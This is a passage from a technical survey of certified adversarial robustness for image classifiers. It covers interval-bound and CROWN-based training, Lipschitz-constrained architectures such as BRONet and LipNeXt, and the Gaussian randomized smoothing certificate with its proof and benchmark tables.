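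L = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

A similar method, CC-IBP, mixes the adversarial scores with the interval bounds and computes one loss from the result. All three methods span a continuous range between adversarial training and IBP training. De Palma and colleagues call this property *expressivity* and consider it crucial to good results.

In the original two-unit example, with b = 1 and a budget of 0.25, the true worst case is z = 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55.

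| Training loss | Score difference used | Loss | Always at least the true worst-case loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 at the original input | 0.37 | No |
| Adversarial | 0.3, if the attack finds the worst point | 0.55 | No |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 | 0.3 and −0.2, losses mixed | 0.58 | No |
| SABR, box one fifth of full size | 0.2, for a box around (1.0, 0.2) | 0.60 | No |
| CROWN-IBP, before the shift to intervals | 0.3, from the linear bound | 0.55 | Yes |
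| IBP worst-case term | −0.2 | 0.80 | Yes |

SABR's box covers only a small part of the perturbation ball, so a worse point may lie outside it. The MTL-IBP loss can fall below the true worst-case loss when the attack misses the worst point. The IBP training loss is also not a strict upper bound when κ is above zero, because the clean loss lowers the total. A low training loss therefore does not certify robustness under any of these methods.

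This does not weaken the final certificate, because a sound verifier bounds the finished network's scores over the whole ball without using the training loss. If training missed a dangerous region, the verifier fails to certify the affected images, which lowers certified accuracy but does not produce a false certificate.

SABR and MTL-IBP networks take more computation to certify after training than plain IBP networks do. Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR and MTL-IBP networks at radius 2/255 with the settings from each method's original publication. CROWN alone certified 46.3% of test images for SABR and 50.1% for MTL-IBP, while the original publications reported 62.8% and 63.2% with complete verifiers. For plain IBP training with Shi and colleagues' settings, CROWN alone certified 53.2%, slightly more than Shi and colleagues had reported.

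### Why the loosest bound trains best

In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, training with interval bounds usually gave better results than training with a tighter bound, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, networks trained with intervals had a certified error of 4.5%, compared with 7.3% for those trained with the tighter Wong–Kolter bound. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the tighter bound gave better results.

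*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) concludes that tighter relaxations create harder optimisation problems. It also finds that, besides tightness, a relaxation's continuity and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights affect training.

CROWN gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU a slope of either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the weights can switch it from one to the other. The rule picks 0 for a pre-activation between −1.01 and 1, and 1 for one between −1 and 1.01. At a pre-activation of −1, this switch drops the line from 0 to −1. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small, predictable effects, but the gradient does not reflect such a jump. The ends of an interval bound, by contrast, always move continuously with the weights.

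Wong and Kolter's choice of line avoids the jump, but its slope is u/(u − l), where the bounds u and l both depend on all the earlier layers. The final bound therefore depends on the weights in a more complicated way than an interval bound does.

On this account, interval bounds outperform tighter relaxations because they are easy to optimise, and the network adapts during training until their looseness matters little. Tighter relaxations might still do better with a better optimiser. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions. It also cites attempts to overcome the optimisation problem, including one by Balauca and colleagues (2025) that smooths the loss with Gaussian noise.

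### Which functions interval bounds can certify

Baader and colleagues (2020) proved that for any continuous function and any error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are accurate to within that tolerance. This is encouraging because better training would not help much if interval-certifiable networks could represent only a few functions. Wang and colleagues later showed that two hidden layers are enough.

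Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit on interval analysis using three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labelled minus, plus and minus. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but for every ReLU network, whatever its architecture, interval analysis fails to prove it at some of these radii.

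The proof begins with the decision boundaries.

1. Suppose a network f is certified at every radius below 1. Then f is positive strictly between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0.
2. The network therefore maps two different inputs to the same output. Mirman and colleagues prove that interval analysis must lose precision between any two such inputs. Some interval [a, b] strictly inside (−1, 1) has an IBP output range that includes 0, although f is positive on all of [a, b].
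3. A ball around 0 with a radius below 1 contains [a, b]. IBP cannot certify that ball, which contradicts the assumption.

The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues fix a tolerance before choosing the network, while Mirman and colleagues require one network to be provable right up to the boundary. If we need certificates only at a radius of 0.99, the ball around 0 ends at 0.99 and the ball around 2 begins at 1.01. A continuous function can equal +1 on the first ball and −1 on the second, with a steep ramp in the gap. Approximating it with a tolerance of 0.5 gives a network whose interval bounds stay above 0.5 on the first ball and below −0.5 on the second. The same argument works for a radius of 0.999 with a different network, but no single network works for every radius below 1.

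Leaving a gap is not enough for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and prove that interval bounds cannot certify any such network at radius r (at most 1) once there are ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 points. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough to make certification impossible.

Mirman and colleagues offer their theorems as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, then about 60%, and the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, which was above 95%. The theorems are only loosely connected to this gap on benchmarks that test at one fixed budget, because the three-point theorem doesn't apply there. Baader and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but that network may be enormous and gradient descent may never find it. How well interval training can work on real images is therefore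 an empirical question.

### Comparing the methods fairly

Answering it requires well-tuned networks. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most publications reported one hand-picked combination. CTBench, a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), tuned the methods more systematically, with a grid search of up to 250 evaluations, but it aimed at certified accuracy alone. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's *Pareto front*, the set of networks for which no other network found is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. They used the same seven-layer convolutional architecture throughout and proceeded as follows:

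1. A statistical model of the results so far proposes the settings expected to extend the front most. They include the learning rate, the length of the schedule, the training budget, the strength of the attack and each method's own trade-off parameters.
2. The search trains one network with these settings and measures its clean accuracy. It estimates certified accuracy with IBP, and tries CROWN-IBP and then CROWN on images that the cheaper bounds cannot certify.
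3. Each run lasts 100 trials. Three runs with different random seeds give 300 trials per benchmark, and their results form one front.
4. If the front has more than five networks, the procedure groups those with nearly identical accuracies and keeps one from each group.
5. α,β-CROWN checks the remaining networks with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and the resulting certified accuracies determine the final front.

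The fast estimates in step 2 do not always rank the networks on the front in their final order. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.76 across all benchmarks but was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The search may therefore have missed some networks that only a complete verifier can certify.

Kaulen and colleagues list two networks from the front for each method and benchmark. The table includes the one with the higher certified accuracy and reports its results as clean / certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet consists of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

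| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

At the two smaller budgets, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead. SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy. For example, another SABR network reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP gives the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on Tiny ImageNet.

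Many earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the original SABR paper reported 28.9% clean and 20.5% certified accuracy, both far below the figures in the table. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, CTBench reported 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy, compared with 76.3% and 60.9% in the table. Part of the improvement for the two older methods came from restoring the gradual shift from clean to worst-case loss that κ controls, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

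Progress has stalled at 8/255. All four methods have networks on the combined front, with clean accuracies from about 51% to 56% and certified accuracies of 34% to 35%. Plain IBP, the oldest of the four, remains competitive. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% at this budget in 2018, so certified accuracy has risen by only about three percentage points in eight years. At 2/255 it rose from 50.0% to 64.5% over the same period. MNIST at a budget of 0.3 also seems close to a ceiling, with IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all between 93% and 94%.

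These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of choosing settings by their results on the test set. They call the practice "clearly problematic" and repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images as a validation set. At 2/255, every validation-tuned front was strictly worse than its test-tuned counterpart, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They conclude that earlier publications substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. If the validation-tuned networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, that would account for part of the difference. The search also trains each candidate only once, so a lucky run can reach the front. Repeated runs differed by a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, so the gap of 0.1 points between SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 is meaningless.

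The final check can take less time than it did. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Cutting the number of trials did more harm.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than certified ones and withstand more attacks, but verifiers can certify far fewer of their predictions. De Palma uses adversarially trained networks as teachers in *knowledge distillation*, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student imitates the teacher's *features*, the values that enter the final layer, while a certified training loss keeps the student verifiable.

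The student has to imitate the teacher throughout the ball, so De Palma bounds the imitation error in the same way as the classification loss. Interval bounds give a range for each student feature, and the end farther from the teacher's value gives an upper bound on the largest squared difference over the ball. An attacked input gives a lower bound on it. CC-Dist, the main version of the method, blends the attacked features with the interval ends using the same α as the CC-IBP loss, and adds the resulting penalty to that loss.

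| Benchmark | CC-IBP, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% |

The figures are averages over six training runs, and the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the margin of error. The teachers are much harder to certify than their students. On the first 500 test images of each dataset, a complete verifier certified 1.2% of images for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and 64.4% for its student. The gap was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, with 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

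Distillation improves results about as much as better tuning does. At 2/255, CC-Dist performs on average about as well as the best networks that Kaulen and colleagues found without a teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, it has higher clean accuracy than their best MTL-IBP network but about three points lower certified accuracy. Whether the two gains add up when the methods are combined remains to be tested.

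De Palma's results also suggest that the networks limit certified accuracy at 8/255 more than the verifier does. The CC-Dist networks correctly classify 36.4% of test images under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the verifier certifies 35.1%. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 1.3 points, compared with about 6 points at 2/255. Larger gains at 8/255 require more accurate and robust networks, which only a different training method or architecture can supply. De Palma suspects a fundamental limitation of ReLU networks at this budget and points to networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, which do better on this benchmark.

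## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. Once we know this constant, certifying an input takes little computation, so the hard part is building a network that has a small, known constant and still classifies well.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L, with l_2 distances for both the input and the vector of class scores.

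1. A change δ to the input moves the score vector by some Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.
2. For a given length of Δ, the margin falls fastest when the top score drops and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount, ‖Δ‖/√2 each. The margin therefore loses at most √2‖Δ‖.
3. The prediction holds as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin M, so the certified radius is M / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. In the worst case, an input change of that size lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up's by 0.25, so the two tie. The most common l_2 budget in this literature is 36/255, or about 0.141. A prediction from a network with L = 1 is certified at that budget whenever the margin exceeds 0.2.

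The margin alone reveals nothing about robustness, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary residual network, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. It starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 there. (Smoothed classifiers have a similar certificate, with random noise taking the place of constrained layers.)

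### Why the layers should preserve length

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so researchers bound it layer by layer. If one layer magnifies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. The constant of a linear layer is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector.

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound but far too large to be useful. Take a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the product is 4^10, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small. The product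 is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

An *orthogonal* matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I and preserves the length of every vector. A chain of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which is also the value of the product bound.

Keeping every spectral norm at or below 1 makes the certificate valid but does not guarantee a large certified radius. If each of ten layers keeps only 80% of the differences between the classes, the margin shrinks to 11% of what orthogonal layers would have preserved, while the certificate is still computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

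### Keeping the layers orthogonal

The simplest method is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks penalise the difference between WᵀW and I, which pulls the weights towards orthogonal matrices without guaranteeing that they get there. GloRo, which Leino and colleagues published in 2021, puts the certificate itself into the loss. During training it estimates the spectral norm of each layer and adds an artificial class with the score

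f_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (f_i + ε·K·‖w_j − w_i‖),

where j is the predicted class, w_i holds the final-layer weights for class i, and K bounds the constant of all the earlier layers. If the artificial class has the highest score, the network does not certify the input. Otherwise the prediction holds within ε. This certificate is never weaker than one that uses √2·L, with L the product of the layer constants, because ‖w_j − w_i‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the final layer.

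A *parameterisation* builds the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and a fixed formula turns V into a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the table, A = V − Vᵀ, and D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of |VᵀV|.

| Layer | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal, at the cost of a matrix inverse |
| SOC | W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … | Orthogonal if the series is complete |
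| AOL | W = V·D^(−1/2) | Constant at most 1, nearly orthogonal after training |
| SLL | x − 2V·D⁻¹·ReLU(Vᵀx + b) | Constant at most 1, with the activation inside the layer |
| BRO (block reflector) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Orthogonal, with no series to cut short |

In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by some angle θ. Stopping the series after A²/2 with θ = 1 radian gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%, so a truncated SOC layer can break its guarantee. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with BRO layers, which reverse the part of the input that lies along the columns of V and keep the rest, so the input's length cannot change. For V = (3, 4), the rows of W are (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28), and each has length 1. V must have fewer columns than rows, because if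 it were square and invertible, the layer would reverse the whole input and W would be −I whatever the weights. A single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but deep networks of them match or beat the alternatives.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because orthogonalising the kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers use the Fourier transform to split a convolution into one channel-mixing matrix per spatial frequency, then apply their formula to each matrix. This uses a lot of memory. When Lai and colleagues compared seven layer types in one architecture, they could fit twelve BRO layers, six Cayley layers, and only two layers of LOT, an older type. Even so, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. The choice of layer seems to affect memory use more than accuracy.

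The third method changes the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step would take W out of the set of orthogonal matrices. *Manifold optimisation* removes the part of the gradient that points out of this set, then multiplies W by exp(A) for a small antisymmetric A. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, the product is too. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) brought this established technique to certification. Because each step is small, *LipNeXt* can truncate the power series for exp(A). For a rotation of 0.03 radians, stopping after the A²/2 term stretches vectors by one part in ten million. These errors still add up, so once per epoch it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

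### Activations and attention

ReLU never magnifies a distance, but an inactive unit has a gradient of zero, so any difference that reaches it disappears. *MinMax* takes units in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. It only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. The absolute value does too, because it only flips signs.

The function |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, illustrates the drawback of ReLU. A ReLU network can write it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has a spectral norm of √2, so we must divide its weights by √2 to satisfy the constraint. The layer that adds the two results needs the same division, so the output is only |x|/2. This halves every margin and certified radius. MinMax instead turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 recovers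 |x|.

A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also solves the problem, so the weakness of ReLU is specific to plain stacks of layers. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x), an SLL layer with V = 1, equals −|x|. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant.

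Self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token (a patch, in an image) with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. With three one-number tokens, 0, s and −s, and every learned weight equal to 1, the output for the first token is 0. Moving that token by a tiny amount t moves its output by (1 + 2s²)/3 times t. The factor is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single constant works for every s. Several substitutes for attention have a Lipschitz constant, but the known bounds on it are loose. In 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

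### Making deep networks certifiable

Residual connections can make the Lipschitz bound loose. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network with its own activations. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if changes in x and g(x) point in the same direction. If g rotates its input by 90 degrees, for instance, the block's true constant is √2 but the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the bound is 4,096 and the true constant is 64.

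Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, solved this with an architecture called LiResNet. In each block, g is a single convolution without an activation, so the whole block is linear and its spectral norm can be estimated directly. The MinMax activation comes after the block. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. An ordinary residual network stayed at about 60%, and a plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% to 59.2% at 12 blocks and failed to train at 18. LiResNet was also the first network with deterministic certificates on full-size ImageNet images. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

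### Losses that seek a margin

With L fixed, the certified radius depends only on the margin, and the training loss determines which images get a large margin. A common variant of the cross-entropy loss subtracts an offset from the true class's score. An offset of √2·L·ε corresponds to a target certified radius of ε. The loss also divides the scores by a temperature. Raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

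The effect can outweigh years of progress in architecture. On CIFAR-10, a 2022 AOL network designed for large margins has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255, compared with only 42.5% for BRONet, the 2025 network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. But BRONet has higher clean accuracy (81.6% against 71.6%) and higher certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (70.6% against 64.0%).

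GloRo's loss pushes away only the closest rival class, which is inefficient when there are many classes. Early in training on Tiny ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. EMMA, the loss introduced with LiResNet, handicaps the true class against every rival. Each handicap is based on the radius the network can currently certify against that rival, limited to between 0 and ε. An image the network gets wrong therefore contributes an ordinary classification loss, and the robustness required grows as the network improves. EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

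An earlier alternative, certificate regularisation, rewards a larger margin on every image without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this cannot work well. They prove a lower bound on the average margin loss that rises as a network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels falls. A small Lipschitz constant limits that capacity, so large margins on easy images leave smaller margins on the others. Their *logit annealing* loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class after the offset and temperature are applied. At β = 1, an image with p = 0.9 contributes 3% as much loss as one with p = 0.5, compared with 15% under plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing.

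### LipNeXt and its predecessors

LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. Each position in the image holds a vector of channels, which a block processes as follows:

1. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix R.
2. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and as many down, left and right. The remaining three quarters stay in place, and values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
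3. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix, and take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Every step preserves length. Without the shifts, the network could not relate neighbouring positions, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%.

Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. This is because a length-preserving filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a filter has two weights, a and b, its inner product with a copy shifted by one position is ab, so one of the weights must be zero. The theorem holds only if the filter is small relative to the image, a condition the published version omits. On a ring of three pixels, for example, a filter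 with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserves length. LipNeXt's certificates do not depend on the theorem, because they require only that shifts preserve length.

The next table compares the three architectures on CIFAR-10. The LiResNet version includes the large orthogonal dense layers that Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) added in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. "Generated data" means that training also used images generated by a diffusion model.

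| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, extended | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet, extended | 83 million | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.5% |
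| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Generated images helped more than any change of architecture. They added about eight points to the certified accuracy of LiResNet and BRONet at 36/255, while replacing LiResNet with BRONet added less than one point. In a separate test of the extended LiResNet, real images alone gave 69.2%, generated images alone 75.4%, and a mixture of three generated images per real one 78.1%. Hu and colleagues think that generated images help because they are easier to classify. A network with a small Lipschitz constant is hard to fit even to its training set, and a lower share of hard images leaves it more capacity for a robust boundary. The benefit grows slowly with more data, however, and Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set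 adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

LipNeXt also needs the extra data to benefit from its size. Without that data, the larger of the two networks in the table has better clean accuracy but worse certified accuracy at 108/255, and certified accuracy fell with further scaling, a sign of overfitting.

ImageNet has far more training images. The table reports clean / certified accuracy. LipNeXt's results at the two radii come from separately trained networks.

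| Network | Parameters | Generated data | l_2 radius 36/255 | l_2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

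At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when BRONet is trained without generated data, but only half a point higher when BRONet is trained with it. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. Its lead in clean accuracy is larger. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is eight points higher than that of LiResNet, the only earlier network with a reported result at that radius. No one has yet reported results for LipNeXt trained with generated data on ImageNet, so its accuracy may still improve.

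The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster than its size suggests. An epoch takes 17.8 minutes on one machine with eight H100 graphics cards, compared with 10.5 for the smaller BRONet. LipNeXt avoids Fourier transforms and trains stably with 16-bit numbers, which occasionally caused overflow in LiResNet. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, its certified accuracy at radius 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width quadrupled. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 layers.

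### Networks for the l_infinity norm

An l_2 radius guarantees only a much smaller l_infinity radius on a large image, so l_infinity certificates need a different design. The margin certificate still works if we measure L in the l_infinity norm and replace √2·L with 2L. For a linear layer, L is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any unit. But networks that bound this sum in every layer perform poorly, even on MNIST.

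*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves a limit on standard Lipschitz networks, which are built from norm-limited linear layers and ordinary activations. The proof uses images whose d pixels are all either 0 or 1. Any two different images of this kind are at an l_infinity distance of 1, so a suitable classifier can certify a radius of 1/2 on all of them. On some datasets of such images, standard Lipschitz networks cannot certify a radius larger than 1/(2d).

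The task of deciding whether an image has any white pixel shows the source of the difficulty. A linear unit that treats all d pixels equally, with absolute weights that sum to 1, gives each pixel a weight of 1/d. A black image then scores 0 and an image with one white pixel scores 1/d. The best threshold is halfway between these scores, so the radius is 1/(2d). For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is about a sixth of a grey level. The maximum over the pixels is the natural solution, but these layers can only compute a scaled-down version of it. For example, writing max(a, b) as a + ReLU(b − a) requires a unit with weights 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2, above the limit of 1.

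*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) had already proposed a unit that avoids this limit. An *l_infinity-distance neuron* computes the distance ‖x − w‖_∞ between its input x and its weights w, rather than their dot product, and adds a bias. By the triangle inequality, changing every input by at most ε changes this distance by at most ε. The neuron therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any weights, as does a network of any depth built from such neurons. With its weights and bias at zero, a single neuron returns the value of the brightest pixel, which solves the white-pixel task with a radius of 1/2.

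These neurons are awkward to train by gradient descent. The distance depends only on the input farthest from its weight, so each image produces a gradient for just one weight per neuron.

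## Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing predicts by a vote over noisy copies of the input, and its certificate holds for a network of any size or architecture. The base classifier f can be any program that assigns a label to an image. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when the image carries random Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

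N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The value of σ is the same for every input.

An adversarial change δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares can change only a little, however jagged f's decision boundary is. The noise is much longer than the changes it protects against. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise at σ = 0.5 has an l_2 length of about 194, while certified radii at that noise level usually stay below 2. The base classifier must therefore recognise very noisy images, which usually takes special training.

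### From differential privacy to a tight bound

In a 2019 paper, Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a certified defence called PixelDP. "DP" stands for differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much the output probabilities of a randomised computation can shift when its input changes slightly. It was developed to hide any one person's record in a database, but the same inequalities limit how far an attacker can shift the vote. Lecuyer and colleagues used them to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius with tools from information theory. Both bounds are loose, because g is always more robust than they indicate. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

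Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g makes the same prediction everywhere within an l_2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. If we know only p_A, we can set p_B to 1 − p_A, the largest share any other class can have. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

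### The worst base classifier is a half-space

To prove the two-class case, we compare X, a noisy copy of the original input, with Y, a noisy copy of the input after a fixed change δ. We know only that f returns the top class for X with probability at least p_A, so we look for the f that meets this condition and returns the top class for Y with the lowest probability.

The table divides the input space into slices perpendicular to δ. For each slice, it lists the probability that X falls in it and the probability that Y does, when σ = 1 and δ has length 1.

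| Distance from x in the direction of δ | Share of X | Share of Y | Ratio of Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| −1 to 0 | 34.1% | 13.6% | 0.40 |
| 0 to 1 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
| Above 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 |

If p_A is 84.1%, the opponent must label slices worth 84.1% of X with the top class. Choosing the first three slices gives that class the smallest possible share of Y, 50.0%. Replacing 13.6 points of the third slice with the whole fourth slice would keep the total for X the same but raise the total for Y to 70.5%. A change of length 1 can therefore produce a tie at worst, which agrees with R = Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1.

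The general proof follows the same lines:

1. At any point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ.
2. The opponent does best by giving the top class the points with the lowest ratios until they hold p_A of X. Any other choice allows an improving trade like the one above. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests.
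3. The worst f is therefore a half-space. It returns the top class wherever δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the other class everywhere else.
4. With this f, the top class's share for Y is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

With more classes, the opponent also gives the runner-up a half-space at the opposite end, where the ratio is highest. The runner-up's share for Y can then rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), which equals the top class's share when ‖δ‖ reaches the R of the full formula.

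### In what sense the radius is tight

For any δ longer than R, the worst-case classifier in the proof matches the known vote shares and changes g's prediction. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than its vote shares at x. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands is exactly an l_2 ball. Certifying robustness in other norms calls for other noise distributions.

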